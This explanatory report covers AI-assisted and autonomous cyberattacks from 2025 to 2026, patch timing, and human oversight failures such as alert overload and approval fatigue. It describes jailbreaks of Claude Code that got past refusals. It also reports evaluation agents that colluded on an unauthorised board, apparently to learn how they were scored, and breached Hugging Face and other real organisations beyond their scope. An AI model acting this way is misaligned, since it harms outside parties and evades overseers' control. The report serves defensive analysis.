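In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 organisations worldwide. A small number of the attacks succeeded. The attackers jailbroke Claude Code and occasionally checked its work, but it performed most of the tasks, from exploring the targets' systems to copying out their data.

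Foxxe Labs' *First AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack Campaign Marks New Era of Autonomous Threats* puts the automated share of the campaign's work at 80 to 90 percent. This figure is hard to interpret because an intrusion involves many routine steps and a few decisions that everything else depends on, so people could do a tenth of the work and still be responsible for most of the success. It is also unclear how well the group would have done without AI, since it had state backing and may have been able to break into some of these organisations anyway.

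A person did much more of the work in the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. CSIS describes a single capable operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to explore hundreds of servers and improve exploits quickly. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the operator had jailbroken it and begun the live attack. The operator directed every stage and decided what to do next, while AI let one person do what would probably have taken a team.

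#### The PaperCut campaign

Investigators know much more about the PaperCut campaign because the attacker left a directory of working files open to the internet. PaperCut is software that tracks and charges for printing, and many schools use it. It usually runs with very high privileges on a server connected to the rest of an organisation's network, which makes it a useful place to start an intrusion.

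PaperCut released emergency patches for two flaws on 27 August 2026. GreyNoise runs decoy servers to study attackers. Its report *Agents Gone Wild* says that a probably Russian-speaking operator began using AI to develop exploits on 31 August. AI agents built a practice network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and tested the exploits there, while other agents drew up lists of targets. According to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, the operator ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding-agent software. The attacker broke into a real victim less than four hours after starting with an empty folder. At full scale, the campaign compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

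GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries. The attacker collected credentials from 280 of them and more sensitive secrets, from the operating system or the wider network, from 147. The attacker became domain administrator, with control over nearly every account and computer on a Windows network, at only 12 organisations. This took five minutes in the fastest case and seven minutes at an American high school.

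The figures can't establish that the agents were good at the first step and poor at the later ones. Some victims' networks were probably better protected than others, and GreyNoise found gaps of several days in which the operator did nothing with the access. The 12 takeovers therefore reflect the operator's attention as well as the agents' ability.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* examines the files themselves and gives the best available account of how the work was divided. The agents compared patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, wrote an attack program, tested it and fixed its faults. After each session they recorded what they had finished, what was blocking them and what to do next, so that a later session could continue. They also sorted failed attacks by cause. One file grouped 291 failures, and later runs treated the groups differently instead of repeating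 the same attempt on every server.

Ordinary scripts carried out much of the attack. The agents wrote these scripts, which could process up to 200 targets at once and retry failures for up to 100 rounds. This was sensible, since a script is faster and cheaper than an LLM at anything predictable. Comparing agents with scripts can therefore mislead, because in this campaign the agents also rewrote scripts that failed, which normally nobody is on hand to do.

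Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* notes that the human operator still set the goals and limits and decided what to do with the access. The files also mention a scan that the user interrupted. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent interruptions. Nobody has established what the operator wanted the access for.

The operator also kept a list of 28 countries to avoid, among them Russia, China and Brazil, but the agents attacked targets in some of them anyway. GreyNoise counted 440 compromised installations, of which 20 were in listed countries, including one of the 12 complete takeovers, in South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why this happened. Blackpoint found that the exclusions changed during the campaign, and that the agents were later instructed to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of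 new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 cases. The agents may have ignored the list, or the operator may not have enforced it properly until after the mistakes, but in either case the operator did not fully control whom the agents attacked.

#### exploit_agent

In November 2026 Google said it had identified attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence was an exposed server holding exploit_agent, a framework that several language models ran together. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the framework monitors popular web applications for security updates. When one appears, it compares the old and new code to identify the flaw the developers fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it against sites that may not have installed the update.

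Each of these steps is familiar, and attackers have long studied released patches for clues. But now no person has to approve the move from one step to the next. Somebody still had to build the framework, pay for access to the models and decide which software to watch. Comments in Russian said the keys for the models were for a "pilot", so the operator may have been testing the system.

The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google has not disclosed how many organisations were affected, who they were or who ran the server. Google's report also doesn't explicitly establish that an exploit written by the framework led to the theft of any of the data. Kelli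 Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, was more definite in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating everything from finding the vulnerability to using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The evidence that attackers have built and run such a system is stronger than the evidence of how well it works, because no victim has been documented.

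### How new the methods are

CSIS argues that fears of autonomous AI attacks are understandable but misplaced. It says AI mostly makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more widely available, and that defenders who prepare for exotic attacks may neglect ordinary ones. It cites the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. Most of these attacks relied on established techniques.

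CSIS also finds that AI helps low-skilled criminals less than one might expect. AI-written malware often contains serious errors, which beginners can't recognise. Two strains of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shared flaws in their encryption because the same AI tool produced both. State hackers also gain less, because they could already do most of what AI offers. CrowdStrike expects AI to most help the groups in between, which know enough to check a model's output but lacked the staff to work at scale.

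Later evidence supports much of this. Blackpoint concluded that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed for the PaperCut campaign, and found no novel technique. The UK's NCSC found old weaknesses behind the incidents it investigated. After the PHP flaws of October 2026, hundreds of AI-generated exploits that did not work appeared online. They still took up defenders' time, because somebody had to check each one.

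Current tools are also noisy. The FBI says ARTEX produces heavy network traffic that can set off alarms. The Dutch centre describes tools that find a creative way round one defence and then fall back on crude steps that leave obvious traces in the logs. Google says the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", though it expects them to become stealthier. For now, a state agency that wants to stay inside a ministry's network for a year has good reason to rely on human hackers. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted by Information Age, thinks well-resourced state hackers still have an advantage in such long operations.

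The sceptics' case is weaker on autonomy. CSIS called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" in an article that predates the PaperCut campaign, in which agents did most of the work against hundreds of organisations. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve any breakthrough with AI. By May it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. Google found the exploit before the attacker could use it widely, and may have prevented a large attack. An assessment of what attackers can do with AI may be out of date within months.

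Familiar methods can also do new kinds of harm when they take little effort to use. Schools have always had old servers and weak passwords, but few skilled intruders would have spent days on each school. An old technique can still harm a school that was safe for this reason. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 compromised PaperCut installations. GreyNoise thinks this is because many PaperCut customers are schools, and that the attacker was not specifically looking for them.

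The known cases may make AI attackers look both clumsier and more common than they are. Investigators learned about the PaperCut campaign, exploit_agent and the agent that switched to n8n because in each case a server had been left exposed. Operators who make that mistake are probably not the best at using AI. Anthropic could see the espionage campaign because the spies used its service, and it would have seen nothing if they had run a model on their own computers. AI attacks may seem more common because AI is now the first thing many investigators look for and journalists write about.

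### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the cases so far, someone wanted to break into another party's systems. In the summer of 2026, however, two leading AI developers found that their own agents had broken into organisations nobody had asked them to attack.

Intruders broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face was not supposed to be a target.

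METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them more than to steal the answers. Their goal of doing well in a test was legitimate, but they attacked an outside company to pursue it. METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than the message count because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote and did.

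Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package published by one of them, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The tests involved hacking, so the models may have attacked real systems while doing roughly what the tests required. That would be a different failure from the one at OpenAI, though both call for a properly sealed test environment. An agent that attacks a real company because this would help with its task, rather than because it mistakes the company for a practice target, could cause similar trouble in an ordinary job where nobody had mentioned hacking.

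The UK AI Security Institute has tested for this second kind of behaviour in a simulation. It used a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked to, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software or services they trust) on targets outside the scope of its task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

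These rates do not apply directly to the customer product, which has the filters switched on. The difference between the models is also hard to interpret, because the institute's figures cover only completed attacks. The earlier model might have been less inclined to go beyond its assigned targets, or it might have tried as often and failed more. If the second explanation is right, later models could cause more of this harm by becoming more competent, even if they are no more willing to exceed their instructions.

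All of this happened in tests. The incidents show that an AI assistant could break into something on its own, and that its developer can take days or months to find out. They don't show how often this would happen, because developers give agents in hacking evaluations tools and encouragement that an office assistant would not have. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

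### Threat models without a hostile person

A threat model usually describes an attacker with a motive. A bank expects thieves, a ministry expects spies, and a small charity may reasonably expect little interest from either. Organisations use these judgements to decide where to spend their money. AI makes the judgements less reliable, in different ways depending on whether a person ordered the attack.

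When a person did order an attack, they still had a motive, but it is less useful for predicting the victims. Because each attempt costs little, the attacker can include organisations that were not worth the trouble before. The operator may not even have chosen the victims. The organisations in South Africa and Brazil were attacked although they were on a list of places to leave alone, so the list would have misled a defender there who had read it.

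An attack that nobody ordered may have no hostile motive. Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from an agent that was trying to raise its score in someone else's test. *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, by the security software vendor Cynet, reports that none of three incidents that summer required a phishing email or a careless click, and that in some cases no human attacker was directing the activity. Defences that look for signs of bad intent may miss an agent that is trying to complete an assignment.

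Deterrence also works differently for AI agents. Human criminals may avoid a target because they fear arrest or retaliation, and spies may stop when they think they have been noticed. A developer can train an agent to avoid breaking the law, but cannot rely on it to fear prison. The threat of punishment still gives the companies that build and run agents a reason to take precautions, but it can't make an agent hesitate during an attack that its owner doesn't know about.

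Security teams already plan for insiders, such as an employee who steals customer records, but their methods are less suited to an organisation's own agents. These teams look for grievances, debts and unusual behaviour, and they assume that most employees would not take part. An agent has no debts, and copies of the same model may share the same faults, so if one uses a password it found, others may do the same. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents on the unauthorised board joined the attack.

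A defender can write a threat model for such an agent without knowing its goals. The company in the earlier example, whose agent used an old administrator's password to finish a sales report, could list every system the agent can reach and every credential in the files it can read, then work out what could happen if the agent used them all. The answer would be the same whether the agent was over-eager, had followed an instruction planted by a stranger or was working for a thief.

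## Speed: attacks that finish before people respond

Chris Betz, Google Cloud's security chief, thinks the belief that human-led workflows would stay the norm has aged badly, because attackers now use automation to move through networks in minutes. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported his remark, which is a short version of an argument that companies selling automated defences often make. The argument has three premises: attacks now finish in minutes or hours; people need longer than that to notice an attack, decide what to do and do it; and the harm is done by the time they act. If all three are true, a defence that waits for people will fail.

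The argument compares two lengths of time. People stop an attack only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

Any of these can range from seconds to months, so the conclusion may be right for one organisation and wrong for another.

### How fast attacks are

The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, how long a criminal intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average was 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case took 27 seconds, according to *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017. The essay points out that an organisation would have to get from the first alert to containment within those 29 minutes.

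But an intruder who has reached a second machine may still be a long way from doing serious damage. Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026) reconstructs an intrusion in which a group called Devman 2.0 took about five days to get from a remote-access device to control of the whole Windows network. Money can disappear much faster. *Inbraak bij eSignFlow en miljarden weg bij Binance* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency worth billions left the exchange Binance in about 20 minutes on 29 October 2026. Those 20 minutes cover only the theft, and preparing it may have taken much longer.

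Preparation also explains some of the most striking attack speeds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* describes an intruder who got from a server running Marimo, a data analysis program, to the gateway of an internal network in eight seconds. Sysdig, which observed the attack, found no sign that the intruder used AI. The intruder had spent about four hours in earlier sessions writing and debugging scripts, and had stored them on the compromised server so that one command would run them all. Somebody watching that server would have had hours to notice the intrusion.

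Attacks by AI agents can also be slow. Amazon observed agents running on Cairn, an open-source penetration testing tool, spend nearly a full day failing to break into university servers before they found a zero-day in a medical imaging application and got in. A defender who noticed the failed attempts could have acted before the break-in, although blocking those attempts might not have protected an application that nobody knew was vulnerable.

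The first premise is therefore true of many single steps, but less often of a whole attack. The argument works only if the fast steps are the ones that do the harm.

### The breach of DIVD

On 25 November 2026 the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) and the security company Merlon published a forensic report on the September break-in at DIVD. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026), a Dutch news account of the investigation, gives a timeline.

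On the evening of 21 September, an intruder using ARTEX got in through two previously unknown flaws in Zammad, DIVD's helpdesk software. When an administrator logged in, the agent took over the session within 1.3 seconds and could then act as that person. Shortly afterwards it used the second flaw to gain root access, the highest level of control over the server. It also obtained administrator rights in Confluence and Jira, which DIVD's staff use to share documents and track projects.

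The intruder was inside for about 26 hours, during which the agent wrote 990 small scripts. DIVD estimates that a person would have written a few dozen at most. The intruder took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and nearly 49,000 email addresses but, according to DIVD, no data on undisclosed vulnerabilities.

DIVD's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. The organisation took 19 hours to act and nine more to close off all access. These add up to about 28 hours, slightly more than the 26 that WATTBA gives for the whole intrusion. WATTBA doesn't explain the difference, but the intruder may have stopped before DIVD closed the last way in.

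Accounts also differ on when DIVD noticed the hack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* gives 24 September. The case list kept by DIVD CSIRT, the group's incident response team, shows a case for the hack starting on the 22nd and one for the Zammad flaws starting on the 24th. Nineteen hours after an evening alert would be the afternoon of the 22nd, which fits the case list better.

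### Which delays a night shift would have removed

The agent took over a session in 1.3 seconds, too fast for any team of people to stop it. But it then stayed for more than a day, and DIVD lost most of that time after its monitoring had already detected the intrusion.

| Stage | Length | Main cause of delay | Effect of a round-the-clock team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to alert | 15 minutes | Detection | Little or none |
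| Alert to first action | 19 hours | Staffing, decision or both | Probably most of it removed |
| First action to all access closed | 9 hours | Finding and closing every way in | Some of it removed |

If somebody had disconnected the helpdesk server an hour after the alert, the intruder would have had 75 minutes instead of 26 hours. At its average pace, the agent would have written about 48 of its 990 scripts in that time. WATTBA doesn't say when the data left, so the agent might already have taken the most valuable data. But even a response thousands of times slower than the agent's fastest step could have prevented much of what followed.

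WATTBA also doesn't say when somebody first read the alert, so it is unclear how much of the 19-hour delay was due to staffing and how much to indecision. DIVD relies mostly on volunteers. If, for example, the alert came at nine in the evening and nobody looked until nine the next morning, the night would account for 12 hours. The other seven would have been during the working day, when volunteers may have been at their jobs or arguing about what to do. A paid night shift would have removed the overnight delay, but not necessarily the rest.

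An analyst on night duty can act immediately only if they have permission to disconnect a server. MalwareTech argues that in many organisations the people who see the alerts don't have that authority. They have to report the incident and wait for other departments to discuss it, which can take days. Tim Burke, who runs the IT company Quest Technology Management, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations should know in advance who has the authority to order containment.

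The final nine hours are harder to judge. An intruder with administrator rights in several systems may have created accounts or copied passwords in any of them, so somebody has to check them all. More staff could have shared this work, but doing it properly would still have taken time. DIVD had also split its network into segments, which kept the intruder from going deeper while people responded.

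The agent was easy to notice. In Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026), DIVD calls the attack "loud and very very messy" and says the agent disrupted its own interception of traffic by trying passwords on many accounts at the same time. A quieter intruder might not have set off an alert within 15 minutes.

By contrast, eSignFlow, a Belgian service that local governments use to sign documents, took much longer to notice an intruder than to end the intruder's access. Lahousse reports that the intruder had access from 03.48 on 22 October until 11.17 the next day. The company identified the incident at 09.30 on the second day, after almost 30 hours, and ended the access less than two hours later. Faster decisions would have made little difference. A night shift would have helped only if its monitoring tools had shown something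 suspicious.

Some organisations don't monitor the systems that attackers enter through. The Dutch public prosecution service had no monitoring on the Citrix NetScaler systems that intruders used to break in during the summer of 2025, according to *Rapport OM, logbestanden en nieuwe lekken in Citrix* (Lahousse, 2026). Having a security team doesn't guarantee that an attack will be stopped either. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes authorised test attacks by the US cyber agency on two organisations. The testers gained extensive control of both networks, although one organisation's security team had detected and contained their first intrusion.

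People do sometimes respond in time. After attackers exploited zero-days in Ivanti software for managing mobile phones, the European Commission found traces of a related attack and contained it within nine hours. The attackers did not compromise any devices, according to OffSeq's *Dutch Authorities Confirm Ivanti Zero-Day Exploit Exposed Employee Contact Data*. Nine hours was fast enough to prevent that harm, though far too slow by the standard of CrowdStrike's average.

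### Time to exploit and time to patch

Attackers also race defenders before any break-in, building an exploit while operators install the patch. Time to exploit is usually measured from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, but the starting point varies by source.

In October 2026 attackers began targeting a critical flaw in Atlassian's Data Center products, which companies run on their own servers. The Hacker News' *Atlassian Data Center Flaw Draws Exploitation Attempts Within Two Hours* (2026) reports attempts within two hours of the publication of details about the flaw. Kovacs' *Attackers Target Critical Atlassian Vulnerability Within Hours of PoC Publication* (2026) reports targeting within hours of the publication of a proof of concept, which demonstrates that an exploit works. Neither interval shows how long customers had been able to install a fix or whether any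 of the attempts succeeded.

The interval can also be negative, because attackers exploit zero-days before disclosure. This can make averages misleading. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs. The average time to exploit is

(−60 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = −7.5 days

Patching can still prevent attacks when the average is below zero. In this example, a company that installed every fix within a week would have patched three of the four flaws before the first attack on them.

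If both times run from the release of the patch, a system's period of exposure to known attacks is

exposure = time to patch − time to exploit

If attackers first exploit a flaw two days after the patch is released, a company that takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed for 28 days. If they started five days before the release, the company is exposed for 35 days, and it would have been exposed for five even if it had installed the patch immediately. These figures are the longest possible exposures, because the first attack anywhere is rarely on this particular company. Automation brings the actual exposure closer to the maximum, since an attacker who can try every server on the internet in a day will soon reach the company too.

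### Why installing a fix is slow

Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities it analysed, according to Exame's *Porto de Santos, Tesouro e Caixa Vida* (2026). An organisation that patched its main office but missed a branch would not have completely fixed the flaw.

The Brazilian magazine's explanation has more to do with how organisations work than with download speed. The same program may run on servers in several branches and in cloud services, each looked after by a different team. Suppose a hospital uses one database program for patient records, in two clinics and in an online booking service. Before updating the records system, its technicians have to test whether the new version works with everything connected to it, because a failed update could stop doctors from seeing allergies and prescriptions.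 They may then have to wait for a maintenance window, a period when the hospital can manage without the system. The clinics may have their own technicians with other priorities, and the booking service may belong to a supplier.

Old equipment may no longer receive updates. Some updates take effect only after a restart, so a technician can install a fix and leave the vulnerable program running. Exame cites NIST's advice to keep an inventory of systems and the people responsible for them, and to check that fixes remain in place. AI could speed up testing, but it can't by itself give one team authority over another team's server or make a hospital accept an interruption.

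Companies can also appear to be improving faster than they are. BugHunt, a Brazilian company that pays researchers to report flaws, reduced the median time to close a report from 15.2 to 3.7 days in a year, but a report can be closed before every affected system is safe. BugHunt's founders recommend retesting serious flaws before declaring them fixed.

Because organisations install fixes slowly, attackers can find targets without having to be fast. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* describes a group that apparently used AI agents in a campaign against Check Point management servers at 22 or more organisations. It remains unclear how the group first got into those servers. In one victim's network, it used a script for a flaw that already had a fix. It also tried flaws in other companies' products, some dating back as far as 2020, and anyone still vulnerable to the oldest had had years to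 remove them.

### When the attack comes before the patch

The first recorded attempt to exploit the PHP flaws of October 2026 came on the 17th, four days before the patches came out on the 21st, so installing them faster could not have protected every site. The time to exploit was −4 days measured from the patches, or −3 days measured from the leak on the 20th.

An operator who installed the patch on the evening of the 21st would have been too late for the first attacks but would have avoided most of the attempts, which came after the release. Patching quickly therefore still matters, but stopping the earliest attacks would take protection that works before anyone knows about the flaw, or somebody willing to switch the site off.

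Some operators did switch their sites off. iDNES.cz's *Šest týdnů kybernetických incidentů v Česku* reports that the Czech government office took its website offline for about two hours on the evening of the release, as a precaution. Part of a Czech university's IT systems went offline the next day, after an attack that the university linked to the worldwide attempts to exploit PHP. The government office acted within hours because it had a warning and could do without its website for an evening, whereas a hospital could not so easily take its patient records offline.

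Attempts also took time to become confirmed break-ins. According to Lahousse's review of 24 to 30 October, the PHP flaws at first seemed harder to exploit than expected, but reports of active abuse came by the end of that week. Operators who patched in the first few days may therefore have been in time, even though attackers had already started trying.

DIVD could not install a fix for the Zammad flaws because none existed, but routine updates might have prevented the break-in. The flaw that let a stranger run code affected versions 6.3.0 to 6.5.4, and Help Net Security reports that attackers could not exploit it in versions 7.0.0 to 7.1.3. These newer versions were available when DIVD disclosed the flaws, nine days after the break-in, and probably before the break-in too. An organisation that installs only urgent fixes would have had no apparent reason to upgrade. DIVD now advises people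 to keep important software up to date even when an update doesn't mention a serious flaw.

### Worms were already faster

People have been too slow for some attacks since long before anyone used an LLM to carry them out. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without help from a person. MalwareTech gives the example of SQL Slammer, a worm from 2003 that doubled its number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds. Starting from one machine, the number after t seconds would be

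N = 2^(t / 8.5)

That gives about 130 machines after one minute and nearly 18,000 after two. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect, but Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes, before any security team could have met to discuss it. The Morris worm of 1988 was slower, but still infected a tenth of the internet within a day.

This is a serious objection to the claim that AI has suddenly made human-led defence obsolete. MalwareTech also notes that the breakout times CrowdStrike reports were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that CrowdStrike has offered little evidence that AI caused the later decline.

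But a worm, like any other script, fails on a computer that lacks the flaw it was written to exploit. In targeted ransomware attacks, criminals have often automated the first break-in and then searched the victim's network by hand for passwords and more powerful accounts. MalwareTech thinks that a fairly simple script could do the manual work on most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered because they already succeed often enough. An AI agent makes this work easier to automate because nobody has to foresee every network.

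The evidence on whether agents can do this reliably is mixed. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, though the network was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. MalwareTech also describes AI-automated attacks as extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with the Dutch cyber centre's statement in November that attackers use AI tools in most current incidents. The agents in the PaperCut campaign went from first break-in to control of a network in as little as five minutes, and the one at DIVD chose its next step after every result.

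Adaptation may also make attacks harder to stop once people respond. WannaCry reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers in 2017, but it encrypted the files on only a few hundred thousand, because a person found and activated a kill switch built into the ransomware. The copies kept spreading, but nearly all of them were now much less harmful. Agents that write new scripts for each victim may not share a weakness like the kill switch. If they all depend on one company's model, that company can cut them off, as long as it notices them. But if the attackers run the model on their own computers, defenders may have to stop each intrusion separately.

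## Attention and judgement: what people miss or wrongly approve

A faster response would have helped DIVD, whose monitoring detected the intruder within 15 minutes. But people with plenty of time can still ignore a real warning or approve a harmful action, for at least four reasons. They may receive more warnings than they can examine properly (alert overload). Their vigilance declines when they have to watch for a rare event over a long period. They may trust a machine's advice or work too much and accept it without enough checking (automation bias). And even when paying full attention, they sometimes can't tell a genuine message, voice or report from a fabricated one.

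Failures of attention and failures of judgement need different remedies. Hiring more analysts may relieve an overloaded team, but it won't help a clerk detect a good imitation of the finance director's voice.

### Ten attacks among ten thousand events

Security teams use software that flags suspicious events for an analyst to check. Suppose a company's systems record 10,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are hostile. The detector catches 90 percent of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

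real alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8 percent, are real. The detector is fairly accurate, but harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless events makes most alerts false.

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 109 alerts take about 18 hours, which is more than two shifts. An analyst working alone has to guess which ones matter. Dismissing an alert unread would be right 92 percent of the time, so the analyst learns that alerts usually mean nothing. The company could hire enough people to check every alert, but the same share would be false, and the new analysts would also learn to expect false alarms.

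A detector that caught every hostile event would barely help, since only 10 of 110 alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help much more, leaving about 19 alerts a day, 9 of them real. But a detector adjusted to flag fewer events usually misses more attacks too. Automated attackers may also add alerts. One intruder's noisy AI tool is easy to notice, but if hundreds of such tools try the same company every day, the one successful break-in may be hard to find among the failed attempts.

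### How often people approve what an agent asks

An AI agent that asks permission for every step creates a similar problem, because nearly all its requests are harmless. Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

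Whether people stop a dangerous command is a better test of carelessness than how often they approve commands, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with declining vigilance.

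The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may have another cause, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts its customers less. But even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

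A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks already switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of answering.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second model reviews actions that could do damage and blocks the ones it classifies as risky. The agent then looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

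Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the automated check missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

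### Approval without understanding

A permission prompt protects the user only if the user refuses harmful actions more often than harmless ones. Someone who refuses 3 percent of requests at random has to answer every prompt but stops only 3 percent of the harmful actions.

People often lack the information they need to judge an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions, and the prompt doesn't display them. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command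 on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

People can wrongly approve an agent's actions even when those actions are described in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions and described each in everyday words. Seven of them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks. People who had to decide on all 18 approved 40 percent of those seven.

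Another group first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, require the agent to ask first or forbid it. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, which postponed the decision. When the agent asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond its tasks. This group answered about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, so fatigue probably does not explain the difference. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

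Not every approval in this study was a mistake. No real money or messages were at stake, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. Nearly everybody approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which was outside the task but fairly harmless. Still, about a third of the people who decided on every action let the agent read private messages it didn't need. People in all the groups reported a high sense of control, so how much control users feel they have is a poor measure of how much they actually have.

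### Work that looks finished

Reviewing completed work is difficult in a different way, because the reviewer has to suspect a problem before looking for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete a series of tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

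Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. When they missed it, they still rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Participants decided for themselves when they had finished, and those who missed a defect stopped early because nothing looked wrong, so the difference doesn't show that more time would solve the problem. Some of the extra time probably also went into repairing the defects they found.

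An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole study an earlier visible failure made no difference. Feedback may work better. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, they caught 51 percent of hidden defects, up from 28 percent, though practice may account for some of the increase.

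Programming skill seemed to help, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the hidden defects, and the six beginners caught 17 percent. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a security analyst who reviews an AI system's conclusion about an alert needs to know how to investigate the alert, and that familiarity with the AI system is not enough.

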